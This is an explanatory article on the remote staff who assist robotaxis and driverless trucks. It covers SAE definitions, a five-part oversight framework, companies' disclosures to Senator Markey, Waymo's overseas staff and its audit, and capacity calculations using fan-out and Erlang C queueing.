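# The competence and accountability of remote humans who oversee autonomous systems

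## What remote staff do for driverless vehicles, and what oversight requires

Remote staff support driverless vehicles, usually from an operations centre that may be in another city or country. When a robotaxi or driverless truck meets a road closure that its software cannot interpret, it can send a request to a remote worker, who looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras and sends back an answer. In some fleets the same person can also move the vehicle slowly by remote control. Companies call these workers agents, specialists, tacticians or operators.

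When a vehicle has no driver on board, remote staff are the obvious people to act as a human check on it. Whether they do depends on what they can see, what they have the power to do and, above all, how problems come to their attention.

### The standard definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and the document is voluntary. It describes roles but imposes no requirements.

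SAE's definitions rest on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time, including steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform that whole task on a sustained basis. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, where robotaxis operate, the ADS drives only under set conditions of place, weather and road type, but it must handle its own failures within those conditions.

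Dealing with a failure means reaching a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, drive itself back to its depot, or stop in its travel path, so a car standing in a live lane can qualify. In a post on the term's ambiguity, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) described it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The ambiguity matters to remote staff because somebody may still have to move a vehicle that has reached its minimal risk condition.

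SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS keeps driving throughout. In one of SAE's two examples, a vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and a remote assistant supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. SAE calls this help "event-driven", meaning that something has to trigger it.

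In remote driving, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs part or all of the driving task in real time. The remote driver does or completes the work of watching for hazards, and can overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, a word SAE avoids because writers use it inconsistently. A remote driver can be close to the vehicle. Someone who stands next to a car and holds down a key-fob button while it parks itself counts as one, because that person must watch for hazards and release the button if, for example, a dog runs into the car's path.

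These definitions date from April 2021. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a revised edition published that September, uses plainer labels for the levels. Level 4 is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Under that label, remote staff have no role in keeping the vehicle safe by driving it, though they may still have considerable influence over where it goes next.

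### From watching a fleet to driving a vehicle

Remote staff can be given several powers that fall between doing nothing and driving, and companies use most of them. Seven companies described the powers they give their staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora's were among the narrowest. Interiano (2026) stated in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can give information and advice but cannot drive.

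Remote staff have the least power when they only monitor a fleet. They can see where vehicles are and whether one has a problem, but watching alone changes nothing on the road. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, has staff monitor its fleet in this way. Staff have more power when they answer a factual question, such as which lane a row of cones closes, and more again when they approve a plan that the ADS has proposed. At May Mobility, approval may let the vehicle do something outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Staff who can suggest a path have more power still, because they originate the plan, as when a worker at Motional asks for two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

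The last two powers let remote staff move the vehicle. A short movement command shifts it a small distance, like the forward or reverse "nudge" described in Tesla's letter to Markey. Remote driving is the greatest power, and Tesla allows it as a last resort at up to 10 mph.

Short movement commands are hard to classify under SAE's distinction between assistance and driving. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the set, says it does not use remote driving, yet it has built a tool that could let a worker prompt a stopped vehicle to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. The key-fob example points to a better criterion than low speed or the word "prompt". The worker is assisting if the ADS still detects obstacles and can refuse to move, but is driving if the worker has to spot the pedestrian, however short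 the movement.

This order ranks powers by how directly a person commands the vehicle's motion, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. A one-word answer to a factual question can make a waiting vehicle move forward, just as drawing a path on a screen can.

### One request, step by step

A request begins with what the AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, calls a trigger, meaning a circumstance the ADS is not designed to handle. In practice the threshold can be lower. Waymo's letter to Markey describes requests in ambiguous situations where more context may help, even if the ADS could confidently proceed. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a vehicle approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the ADS cannot determine which lane they are meant to close.

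When the ADS sends a request, the vehicle may stop or keep driving, depending on the company and the situation. At Motional, the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly during most of these exchanges. Software then assigns the request to a worker. At Waymo, the worker must be free and certified for that type of request, so whoever receives it has probably not been following the vehicle and is seeing the scene for the first time.

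The worker's screen shows a question and the means to answer it. Waymo's staff see live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected around the vehicle. They can rewind the available feeds to see how the scene came about. This is a good deal of information, but the question directs the worker's attention to part of it, so someone asked which lane the cones close will look at the cones.

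While the worker looks at the situation, the ADS continues to process sensor data and may work out how to proceed on its own. Waymo says it does so before an answer arrives in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise the worker selects an answer or, in harder cases, proposes a path. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

The ADS then checks the answer against the current scene, which may have changed since the worker saw it. In an example from Waymo, a worker suggested a route that a cyclist was about to enter, and the vehicle waited until the road was clear before moving. The ADS can also reject a suggestion. If nothing works, the vehicle stays where it is and the company sends a crew to fetch it. Meanwhile, the worker has returned to the pool to wait for the next request, probably from another vehicle.

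Companies rely heavily on that final check when they argue that a remote worker's mistake cannot make a vehicle unsafe. The argument is reasonable when the worker proposes a path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much weaker when the worker supplies a fact. The ADS sent the question about which lane was closed because it could not determine the answer itself, so it has little to check the worker's answer against. A wrong answer can therefore pass the check, as one apparently did in the Austin case described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator.

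### Why help on request misses unnoticed errors

This cycle starts only when the ADS requests help. If the ADS misinterprets a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and remote assistants have no reason to check the scene.

SAE distinguishes monitoring, which means looking without waiting for a signal, from receptivity, which means being able to respond once a signal comes. A person who hears a telephone ring was receptive but not necessarily monitoring the telephone, and a remote assistant is in the same position. SAE's term "supervise" covers both monitoring a system and correcting it, and applies only at Levels 1 and 2, where a human driver is responsible throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the ADS monitors its own performance.

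Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, and says that Waymo's staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but Zoox says they are not "in the loop" until a request comes. Someone watching many vehicles might well notice one that has stood still for ten minutes, but would have to pay much closer attention to notice that a moving one had just misread a signal.

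A little arithmetic shows how firm the limit is. Suppose an ADS is heading for a mistake in *N* situations, sends a request in a share *d* of them, and gets a correct and timely answer in a share *c* of those requests. The number of mistakes left is

*N*(1 − *dc*).

Take 100 situations, purely as an illustration, with requests in 80 of them. If workers put right 90% of those, 28 mistakes remain. If workers are perfect, 20 remain. Better training or more staff cannot bring the figure below 20, because the other mistakes never reach a person. (The formula is generous to the workers, too, as it leaves out cases where a bad answer spoils something the ADS would have got right.)

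A count of requests also cannot be used to measure *d*, because it includes only the situations that the ADS flagged. Waymo reports that improvements to its ADS have reduced requests per mile. Requests would fall if the system made fewer mistakes, but they would also fall if it had merely become more confident. Telling the two apart requires a record of errors from another source.

People can also learn of a problem in other ways. A passenger may call for help, as Tesla's riders can, or a police officer may step in. Staff who review recordings may find the error later, which could improve the next version of the software but would be too late to help on that trip.

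The companies reply that real-time safety was never the remote assistant's job. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody answers its request, and Waymo says that requests are not meant to help with avoiding collisions. This is consistent with SAE's definition, which gives the purpose of remote assistance as continuing the trip. But the companies thereby concede that remote assistance is not continuous human supervision. The British standards body draws a sharper line between assistance and driving. BSI (2023) counts "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" from beyond line of sight as remote driving, and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. Under these definitions, a person whose job is to catch errors the machine hasn't noticed, as they happen, is a remote driver even when not touching the controls.

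### Five tests of oversight

SAE classifies people by the role they have by design, regardless of how well they perform it. According to SAE, a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. Judging oversight therefore requires different questions, and the five tests here are this reference's own framework, not taken from any standard or regulator.

1. Information: the person learns that there is a problem and can see enough of the scene to recognise what the machine has got wrong.
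2. Time: the person can understand the scene and respond before the machine's action has taken effect.
3. Authority: the person can stop or change what the machine does, including when the machine has not asked.
4. Skill: the person knows the road rules, the machine's weaknesses and the tools well enough to choose the right correction.
5. Answerability: an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the result and bear the consequences.

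The first four depend on one another, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. An expert with clear video and a stop button cannot correct anything if no request for help arrives. Which test is hardest to meet also depends on the worker's powers. For a remote driver it is time, because delayed video delays the driver's reaction, whereas someone who watches a whole fleet may have enough time but no way to intervene. For a worker who approves plans, information and skill matter most, because a log records a quick approval the same way whether or not the worker understood the scene.

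Answerability differs somewhat from the other four because it matters even when they hold. Companies usually say that the ADS remains in control and the worker only advises. This puts authority in software, which cannot explain itself to an investigator or pay a fine. It also leaves unclear whether the worker, the worker's employer or the company that runs the fleet is answerable for the consequences when the software acts on a worker's bad advice.

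## What companies say about their remote staff

The fullest public account of these workers comes from an exchange of letters in early 2026. On 3 February Edward Markey, a Democrat on the Senate committee that handles transport, sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked about matters including how often staff intervene, where they work, what licences they hold and which crashes they had played a part in (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A day later Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of Waymo's staff work overseas. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), he disclosed this only when the senator questioned him. The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back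 Seat Operators* (2026) on 31 March, alongside their answers.

The letters are probably right about where a company's offices are, because a former employee could easily disprove a false statement. Admissions against a company's interest are also credible, such as Waymo's confirmation that it has staff in the Philippines and Tesla's confirmation that its staff can drive a car remotely. The letters are poor evidence of how well remote staff do their work. They can establish that a company has a rule about breaks or retraining, but not that staff follow the rule or that it improves their answers. None of the seven letters gives an error rate for remote staff.

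### Who does the work

The table compares what each company told Markey, with corrections from his office's follow-up correspondence.

| Company | What staff can do | Where they work | Driving licence | Screening and sobriety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US licence and five years' driving history | Driving record; drug and alcohol tests for applicants, and later on suspicion |
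| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence | Criminal, driving and sex-offender checks; questionnaire and manager's assessment before each shift |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths | Las Vegas | US licence, except for a few staff with a physical disability | Background check; possible test if someone shows signs of impairment |
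| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States, sites not named | US licence | Clean driving record; regular drug tests modelled on federal transport rules |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto | US licence held for three years | Criminal and driving records; drug test on entry, then random, suspicion and post-accident tests |
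| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; a US team can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Local licence, so a Philippine one for overseas staff | Criminal check; five clean years of driving; tests for drugs, colour vision and spatial recognition; random drug and alcohol tests |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess scenes, suggest paths | United States, several centres | US licence | Driving record, background check, drug screening |

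Only Waymo gave a number for its staff. In February it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though some of the vehicles were probably charging or parked. The total number of assistants must be much larger, because filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays.

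Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 remote staff as overseeing the 3,000 robotaxis, but Waymo says they don't watch any of the cars until a request comes in. The figure of 70 is out of date. Waymo was carrying passengers in six US cities when it wrote to Markey, and by August 2026 it had driverless cars in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo said in February that its staffing would change as its software needed less help per mile, so the number of staff may not have grown in proportion to the fleet.

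About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The American half includes the entire Event Response Team, the senior group that handles collisions, police and tow trucks. If that team spends its time on emergencies, well over half of the people answering ordinary questions about cones and blocked lanes are in the Philippines. Waymo supervises its overseas staff through vendors, whose supervisors check the quality of the work with Waymo's own managers. Tesla stresses in its letter that all its remote staff are its own employees, and Interiano says Aurora's remote staff are eligible for bonuses and shares in the company. Using a vendor adds a layer between the company running the cars and the person advising them, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a mistake.

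The companies also differ in whom they want to hire. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and prefers a science degree in a related field. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing and know the local traffic laws. Aurora has retrained some of the commercially licensed drivers who used to sit in its test trucks. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to have English at level B2, which is upper intermediate on the European scale. Any of these approaches might be a sensible way to find people who read a road scene well, but none of the companies offers evidence that its own works better than the others.

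Waymo gives the most specific figure on sobriety, saying that 45% of its assistants undergo a random drug and alcohol test every three months. If each quarter's selection is independent, a given worker has about a 91% chance of being tested at least once in a year. May Mobility relies more on self-reporting. Before every shift, its staff fill in a questionnaire that includes questions about whether they are sober and well rested, and a manager then judges whether they are fit to work.

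### Training, hours and scoring

| Company | Training | Shifts and breaks | One-way latency | Logging and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week; breaks away from the desk | Not given | Records each session under the worker's own ID |
| May Mobility | Multi-day bootcamp, simulations, certification, supervised work with live vehicles | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus 30-minute lunch | 100–140 ms usually; 500 ms at worst | Logs every proposal; records workers' screens; managers watch live |
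| Motional | About 60 days in classroom, on closed course and on the job | Not given | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Logs each interaction; reviews those relevant to incidents |
| Nuro | Structured programme, no details | Not given | 200 ms | Logs and reviews interactions |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind the wheel, then simulated cases and a team leader's approval | 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks, 30-minute lunch; at most five days in a row | Not given | Logs all actions; audits selected sessions weekly |
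| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations from recorded events; a test for each type of request | Nine-hour shifts; staff can log out for a break | Medians of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad | Logs every interaction; audits regularly; outside audit in 2025 |
| Zoox | Meets California's requirements; more training for new tools or areas | "Regular breaks", hours not given | 333 ms at worst | Records every input; supervisors watch live |

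Motional is the only company to say how long its training lasts. It takes sixty days, but in its letter Motional doesn't say how that time is divided between lessons and supervised work, or how many candidates fail. May Mobility describes the clearest sequence. Trainees pass tests on policy and in simulation, then assist live vehicles on private roads under close supervision, and then assist them on public roads. Waymo certifies workers separately for each type of request, requires them to recertify every six months, and blocks the tools for any type they aren't certified to handle. Blocking the tools is a safeguard against a novice receiving a difficult request, provided the software assigns the request to the right category.

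Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week, to cover trucks that run day and night. May Mobility's mostly work from 9:45 in the morning to 6 in the evening, with 80 minutes of breaks and just under seven hours of active work. The shorter shift isn't necessarily less tiring, because the workload also depends on how often the vehicles request help. Constant requests may wear people out over seven hours, while a request every hour or two may leave them bored over twelve. Neither company says how often its vehicles request help, so it's unclear whether boredom or fatigue is the greater risk at either one.

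Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, the time a worker spends on one request. Motional also measures how long it takes to connect to a vehicle and resolve its problem. Speed matters because a waiting robotaxi may be blocking a lane. But a worker who expects a reprimand for slowness has a reason to approve a plan after one glance at the screen. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman describes a hypothetical badly paid assistant who does this as a call-centre timer runs down. Waymo may well weight correctness heavily enough to prevent this, but its letter does not include the weights or the handling time it considers too long.

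Companies also handle mistakes in different ways. Waymo immediately decertifies an assistant and requires remedial training before the person returns to live work. Tesla takes a worker off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. At May Mobility, a manager counsels the worker and staff turn the mistake into a simulation for later training, though repeated or serious errors can lead to dismissal. Aurora investigates what caused an error and may change its tools as a result. It also promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns.

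Waymo's rule is the strictest of these. However, reviewers check only a sample of events, so they will miss some wrong answers, and a worker who expects to lose a certificate has little reason to report a mistake that the reviewers missed. Aurora's approach seems more likely to reveal such errors, but only Aurora's internal records could show whether it does.

### What the companies would not tell

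The gaps in the letters are as informative as the answers:

- How often staff intervene, and how often their input changes what the vehicle does. All seven companies withheld this.
- How many vehicles one worker supports. Again, nobody gave a ratio.
- How many remote staff there are. Only Waymo gave a number, while May Mobility called its own "relatively small".
- Copies of internal policies. Nobody supplied any, although Aurora listed the topics that its policies cover.
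- Crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo withheld the information, Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, and Aurora and Nuro gave no direct answer.
- Worst-case latency. Only May Mobility and Zoox supplied it, in follow-up messages to Markey's office.

The most serious omission is how often remote staff intervene, and the companies gave several reasons for leaving it out. May Mobility argued that the industry has no standard definition of an assistance session, so published figures would not be comparable and might mislead. This is a fair point. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to disengage the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey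 called the discrepancy unexplained. The operator and the company may have been counting different events, since a vehicle can send staff a question without anyone switching off its automation. But companies can resolve this ambiguity by publishing their definitions with their figures, and May Mobility could have done so in a sentence.

Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is "not material" to the performance of its system because so few requests end up needing an answer. That is a good reply to the question about the raw number, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions ended in human input that altered the vehicle's plan. That proportion would exclude the requests that Waymo says inflate the count. If it is as small as Waymo implies, publishing it would support the company's argument.

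Waymo's other reason is that rivals could learn from the data how good its software is and how it plans to grow. This worry is plausible for figures broken down by city and hour, which is how Waymo keeps them, but much less so for a single national rate per thousand miles. Waymo also classed its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, though the same letter gave the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet. Tesla cited trade secrets too, and Nuro added security and privacy. Several companies offered to say more in private, which might satisfy a senator but would not inform the public.

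Koopman partly supports the companies, saying in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help might hurt a company's economics without being a safety problem. He is right about the average rate, since a cautious vehicle may ask often and drive well. But frequency also matters when many vehicles ask at once, because there may not be enough people free to answer. Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area of a San Francisco power cut during 11 hours of 20 December 2025. It also said that its vehicles may ask staff to confirm that it is safe to cross a junction with dead traffic lights. The highest number of requests in an hour would be a better indicator of that risk than a yearly average, but Markey didn't ask for it.

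Motional disclosed a little more than the other companies. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share was about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it probably is, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes around obstacles. But Motional gave no totals, so the percentages don't show how much help the vehicles need. Total requests may have fallen, or requests about other problems may have risen.

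The refusals to discuss crashes matter most in Waymo's case. Two weeks after Waymo declined to describe any incident involving remote assistance, the NTSB published its preliminary account of the Austin school bus incident. Waymo and Zoox don't ask the federal regulator to hide the narratives in their collision reports, though, so readers can find some of these events. They can find only those that met the reporting threshold and in which the company thought the remote worker's role worth mentioning.

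### Whether it matters that staff are overseas

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff for US vehicles, and Markey wants all such work brought back to the United States. His reasons concern delay, security, driving licences and the reach of American law, and some are much stronger than others.

Delay gets the most attention in Markey's report but is its weakest criticism. His office points out that Waymo's median latency for overseas staff, 250 milliseconds, is two-thirds higher than for its American staff. Waymo replies that physical distance matters much less than the route a signal takes through the network, noting that its two US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. This is weak evidence, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A thousand miles therefore adds only about 8 milliseconds,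 too little to show in a figure rounded to 150. The 11,000 kilometres or so between Manila and San Francisco add at least 55 milliseconds, more than half of the extra 100, so Markey is right that distance matters.

Markey's case is much weaker on the consequences of the extra delay. A car at 25 mph covers just over a metre in 100 milliseconds, and it is often stationary while it waits for an answer. The delay is also small compared with the seconds a worker needs to read the scene. Markey's letter cites research in which a latency of 300 milliseconds impaired driving, but that research concerned remote driving, and he concedes in his own report that nobody has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. By that reasoning, Tesla, which gave no latency figure, is the company to press hardest, because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

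Much of this dispute arises because the companies answered a narrower question than Markey asked. He wanted to know how long it takes a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's response. Most of the companies gave only the time a signal spends in transit. Waymo's "matter of seconds" from request to answer comes closest, but it is an average with no worst case. The worst case can be much longer than the typical one. May Mobility's usual delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds, and its worst is 500. No company has published how long its slowest requests take from start to finish, which is the figure that matters for a vehicle waiting in a live lane.

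Markey warns that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo says its overseas staff cannot steer or accelerate a car, and if that is accurate, an intruder could not do so either. An intruder could still give false answers to vehicles that asked for help, or leave them waiting. Waymo describes precautions against this, including restricted entry, hardware keys for logging in and a ban on personal devices, and says it can transfer work to another centre if one fails. Having four sites in two countries probably makes the service more resilient to a storm or a power cut. Markey also notes that foreign rather than American data-protection rules may govern an overseas site. This is a reasonable concern about video from cars on American streets, and Waymo offers only technical replies to it.

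Whether remote staff need a driving licence is harder to judge. Markey calls a licence a basic standard of competence and says that a foreign one is no substitute, because the rules of the road differ. But the rules also differ between American states, and an assistant in Michigan may advise a car in California without ever having driven there. Knowing the rules where the car is matters more than holding either licence. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in those rules, but it hasn't published what the training covers or how many people pass. A licence also certifies physical abilities, which someone answering a question on a screen may not need, and a few Motional staff have no licence because of a disability. A licence may be more useful for the reason Aurora gives, which is that it lets the company look up an applicant's driving record.

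The argument about legal reach is the strongest, and Koopman makes it better than Markey does. If bad advice from an assistant abroad led to a death, American police could hardly give that person a sobriety test and might have trouble finding them. A court would struggle to hold them responsible, especially if their employer had told them they had no role in safety. Koopman wants remote staff to work in a specified jurisdiction, possibly the same state as the vehicles, and wants companies to keep logs that identify the person behind every interaction. Waymo's logs and individual accounts partly meet the second demand, but they don't bring the person within reach of an American court. This objection would hold even if the Philippine staff were better at the job than the American staff.

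In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also complained that at the hearing Waymo neither called its overseas staff drivers nor denied that they were. Waymo did deny it in a letter to Markey 13 days after the hearing, which said the company uses no remote drivers. That may not satisfy Koopman, who thinks supplying a single input can be enough to make someone a driver.

In FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, an article about a driverless truck company, Omar Villarreal of the Texas Department of Public Safety says that miscommunication or a poor connection can waste valuable time in an emergency. Waymo largely addresses this concern by having its American team deal with police and firefighters. But it is still unclear whether its overseas staff answer everyday questions as accurately as its American staff. Waymo scores its assistants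 on correctness, so it could settle much of the argument by publishing error rates by site.

### The outside audit and its yardstick

Of the seven companies, only Waymo has evidence from an outside audit. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's training and working practices and spent several days observing operations at one of its centres. According to Waymo's letter, they also covered cybersecurity and checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry best practice.

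The audit is some evidence that the training programme is real, because people from outside the company watched staff at work and Waymo would have found it hard to keep up a pretence for several days. But the auditors checked whether Waymo conformed to a document, not whether its staff give the right answers. Waymo's announcement contains no error rate or sample of reviewed requests, and doesn't identify the centre. A visit to Arizona would reveal little about supervision by vendors in the Philippines.

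The value of the audit therefore depends on the document, the 25-page *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* of November 2023. According to AVSC's abstract, it contains a high-level description of the process, examples of situations that might trigger a request, a partial list of data that could help the assistant, and "suggestions on training to be considered". A company could follow those suggestions by considering them, without adopting any. In his letter, Markey criticises the document for failing to identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce.

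The industry wrote the standard that Waymo's auditors later used. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and SAE International founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in 2019. By November 2023, when the standard came out, the members included Aurora, Cruise, Motional, Waymo and Zoox, according to Torc, a driverless truck company that had just joined. Waymo had joined that January, according to AVSC. Aurora says that it "led the charge" on the definitions. SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024) explains that the practices are voluntary and that the consortium publishes one only when every member agrees. The people who know a technology best often write its first engineering standards, but the consortium's rule also let Waymo block anything in this one that it found unacceptable.

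According to AutoVision News, the practice treats remote driving as critical to safety but not remote assistance, an assumption that is especially convenient for the companies. Remote assistance is not critical only if the ADS can always catch a bad answer from an assistant, which the Austin case puts in doubt. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, starts from the opposite assumption. Its report on operations centres recommends that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as critical to safety until they have enough evidence that it is not. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the companies, because outsiders have been able to measure so little. Auditors applying MITRE's principle would have had to examine what happens when an assistant is wrong.

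The consortium's text may gain influence abroad. A proposed revision to the UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which explains draft United Nations rules on automated driving, would cite the text as a reference on remote support. The drafting group had failed to agree on definitions for that subject.

The industry has since partly filled the gap on training. On 25 August 2026 AVSC (2026) published a separate best practice on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and on the human factors that affect their performance. According to the abstract, the document is also meant to standardise how companies talk about their programmes and so increase public trust. TÜV SÜD had finished its work at Waymo at least nine months earlier, so its favourable verdict on the training was based on the more limited suggestions from 2023.

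## Calculations of how many vehicles one person can support

None of the seven companies told Senator Markey how many vehicles one remote worker supports. That number depends mainly on how long a vehicle runs without help and how long a person takes to help it. Researchers have built formulas from these two quantities, and some can be applied to Waymo's published figures. The formulas give an upper limit on how much work a given staff could do, but they don't measure whether the staff's answers would be right.

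### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can support before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a robot that someone instructs and then leaves alone. Its performance declines, and the time until it falls below an acceptable minimum is the neglect time, *NT*. The person then spends an interaction time, *IT*, putting it right. A full cycle therefore lasts *NT* + *IT*, and the robot needs the person for *IT* of it. The number of robots one person can serve in turn is

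fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

The 1 in the formula counts the robot that the person is helping while the others run. Olsen and Goodrich write "interaction effort" in place of *IT*, because an observer can't tell when someone is thinking about a robot. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) uses times and gives the formula in its second form.

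If a vehicle runs for 30 minutes unaided and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 1,800/30 + 1 = 61 vehicles. But to support 61, the worker would have to be busy every second of the shift, with each request arriving just as the last one ended. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the worker below that level reduces the number of vehicles from 61 to 42.

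The inputs are also less reliable than they look. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time even though the robot gets less done, and that each robot takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, found that one person could handle parallel requests within limits. Those limits depended largely on how long a vehicle could be neglected and how many missed requests were tolerable, both of which the company has to decide.

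Cummings and Mitchell's main objection to the simple formula is that it leaves out waiting. They add a waiting time, *WT*:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If each vehicle in the example waits 60 seconds for attention, fan-out drops from 61 to 1,800/90 + 1 = 21. A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones, using one of four levels of automation. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting when the workload was low and 72% when it was high. Including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut came at the highest level of automation, where the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. These percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level.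 Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

A remote assistant should lose less time to unnoticed problems, because vehicles alert the assistant when they need help. The remaining delay comes from the queue. The revised formula counts the time a vehicle waits while the worker helps another one as lost working time, which it isn't, so 21 is a cautious estimate. A bigger problem is that waiting time grows with the number of vehicles, so it isn't a fixed input. If the 61 vehicles sent their requests at random times instead of in perfect rotation, the average wait would be nearly three minutes, according to a standard queueing calculation.

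### Queueing for a shared pool

Requests usually go to whichever worker is free, as in a call centre, and Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, borrows the formula that call centres use to plan their staffing, known as Erlang C. Let λ be the number of requests per hour, μ the number one worker can complete per hour, and *m* the number of workers. The load, *a* = λ/μ, is the average number of workers busy at once. Erlang C gives the probability *P* that everyone is busy when a request arrives, and the average wait is then

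*W* = *P*/(μ(*m* − *a*)).

Waits climb steeply near full use because the formula divides by the spare capacity, *m* − *a*. Going from 98% busy to 99% busy halves the spare capacity and so more than doubles the average wait. The table applies the formula to requests that take 30 seconds on average.

| Share of time staff are busy | One worker | Pool of 10 | Pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
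| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 39 seconds |

A large pool does much better than a small one because a rush of requests from some vehicles usually coincides with a lull from others. This is a strong argument for running one big centre, or several that share work, instead of a small team in each city. The drawback is that the manager of a pool of 70 sees almost no queue at 90% use, and so gets little warning before a serious one forms.

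### A ceiling on Waymo's request rate

Waymo's public figures put an upper limit on how often its vehicles can get human help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet that drove over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. Waymo hasn't published how long its assistants take to handle a request, but if each request took 30 seconds, one assistant could answer 120 an hour. All 70 could then answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven.

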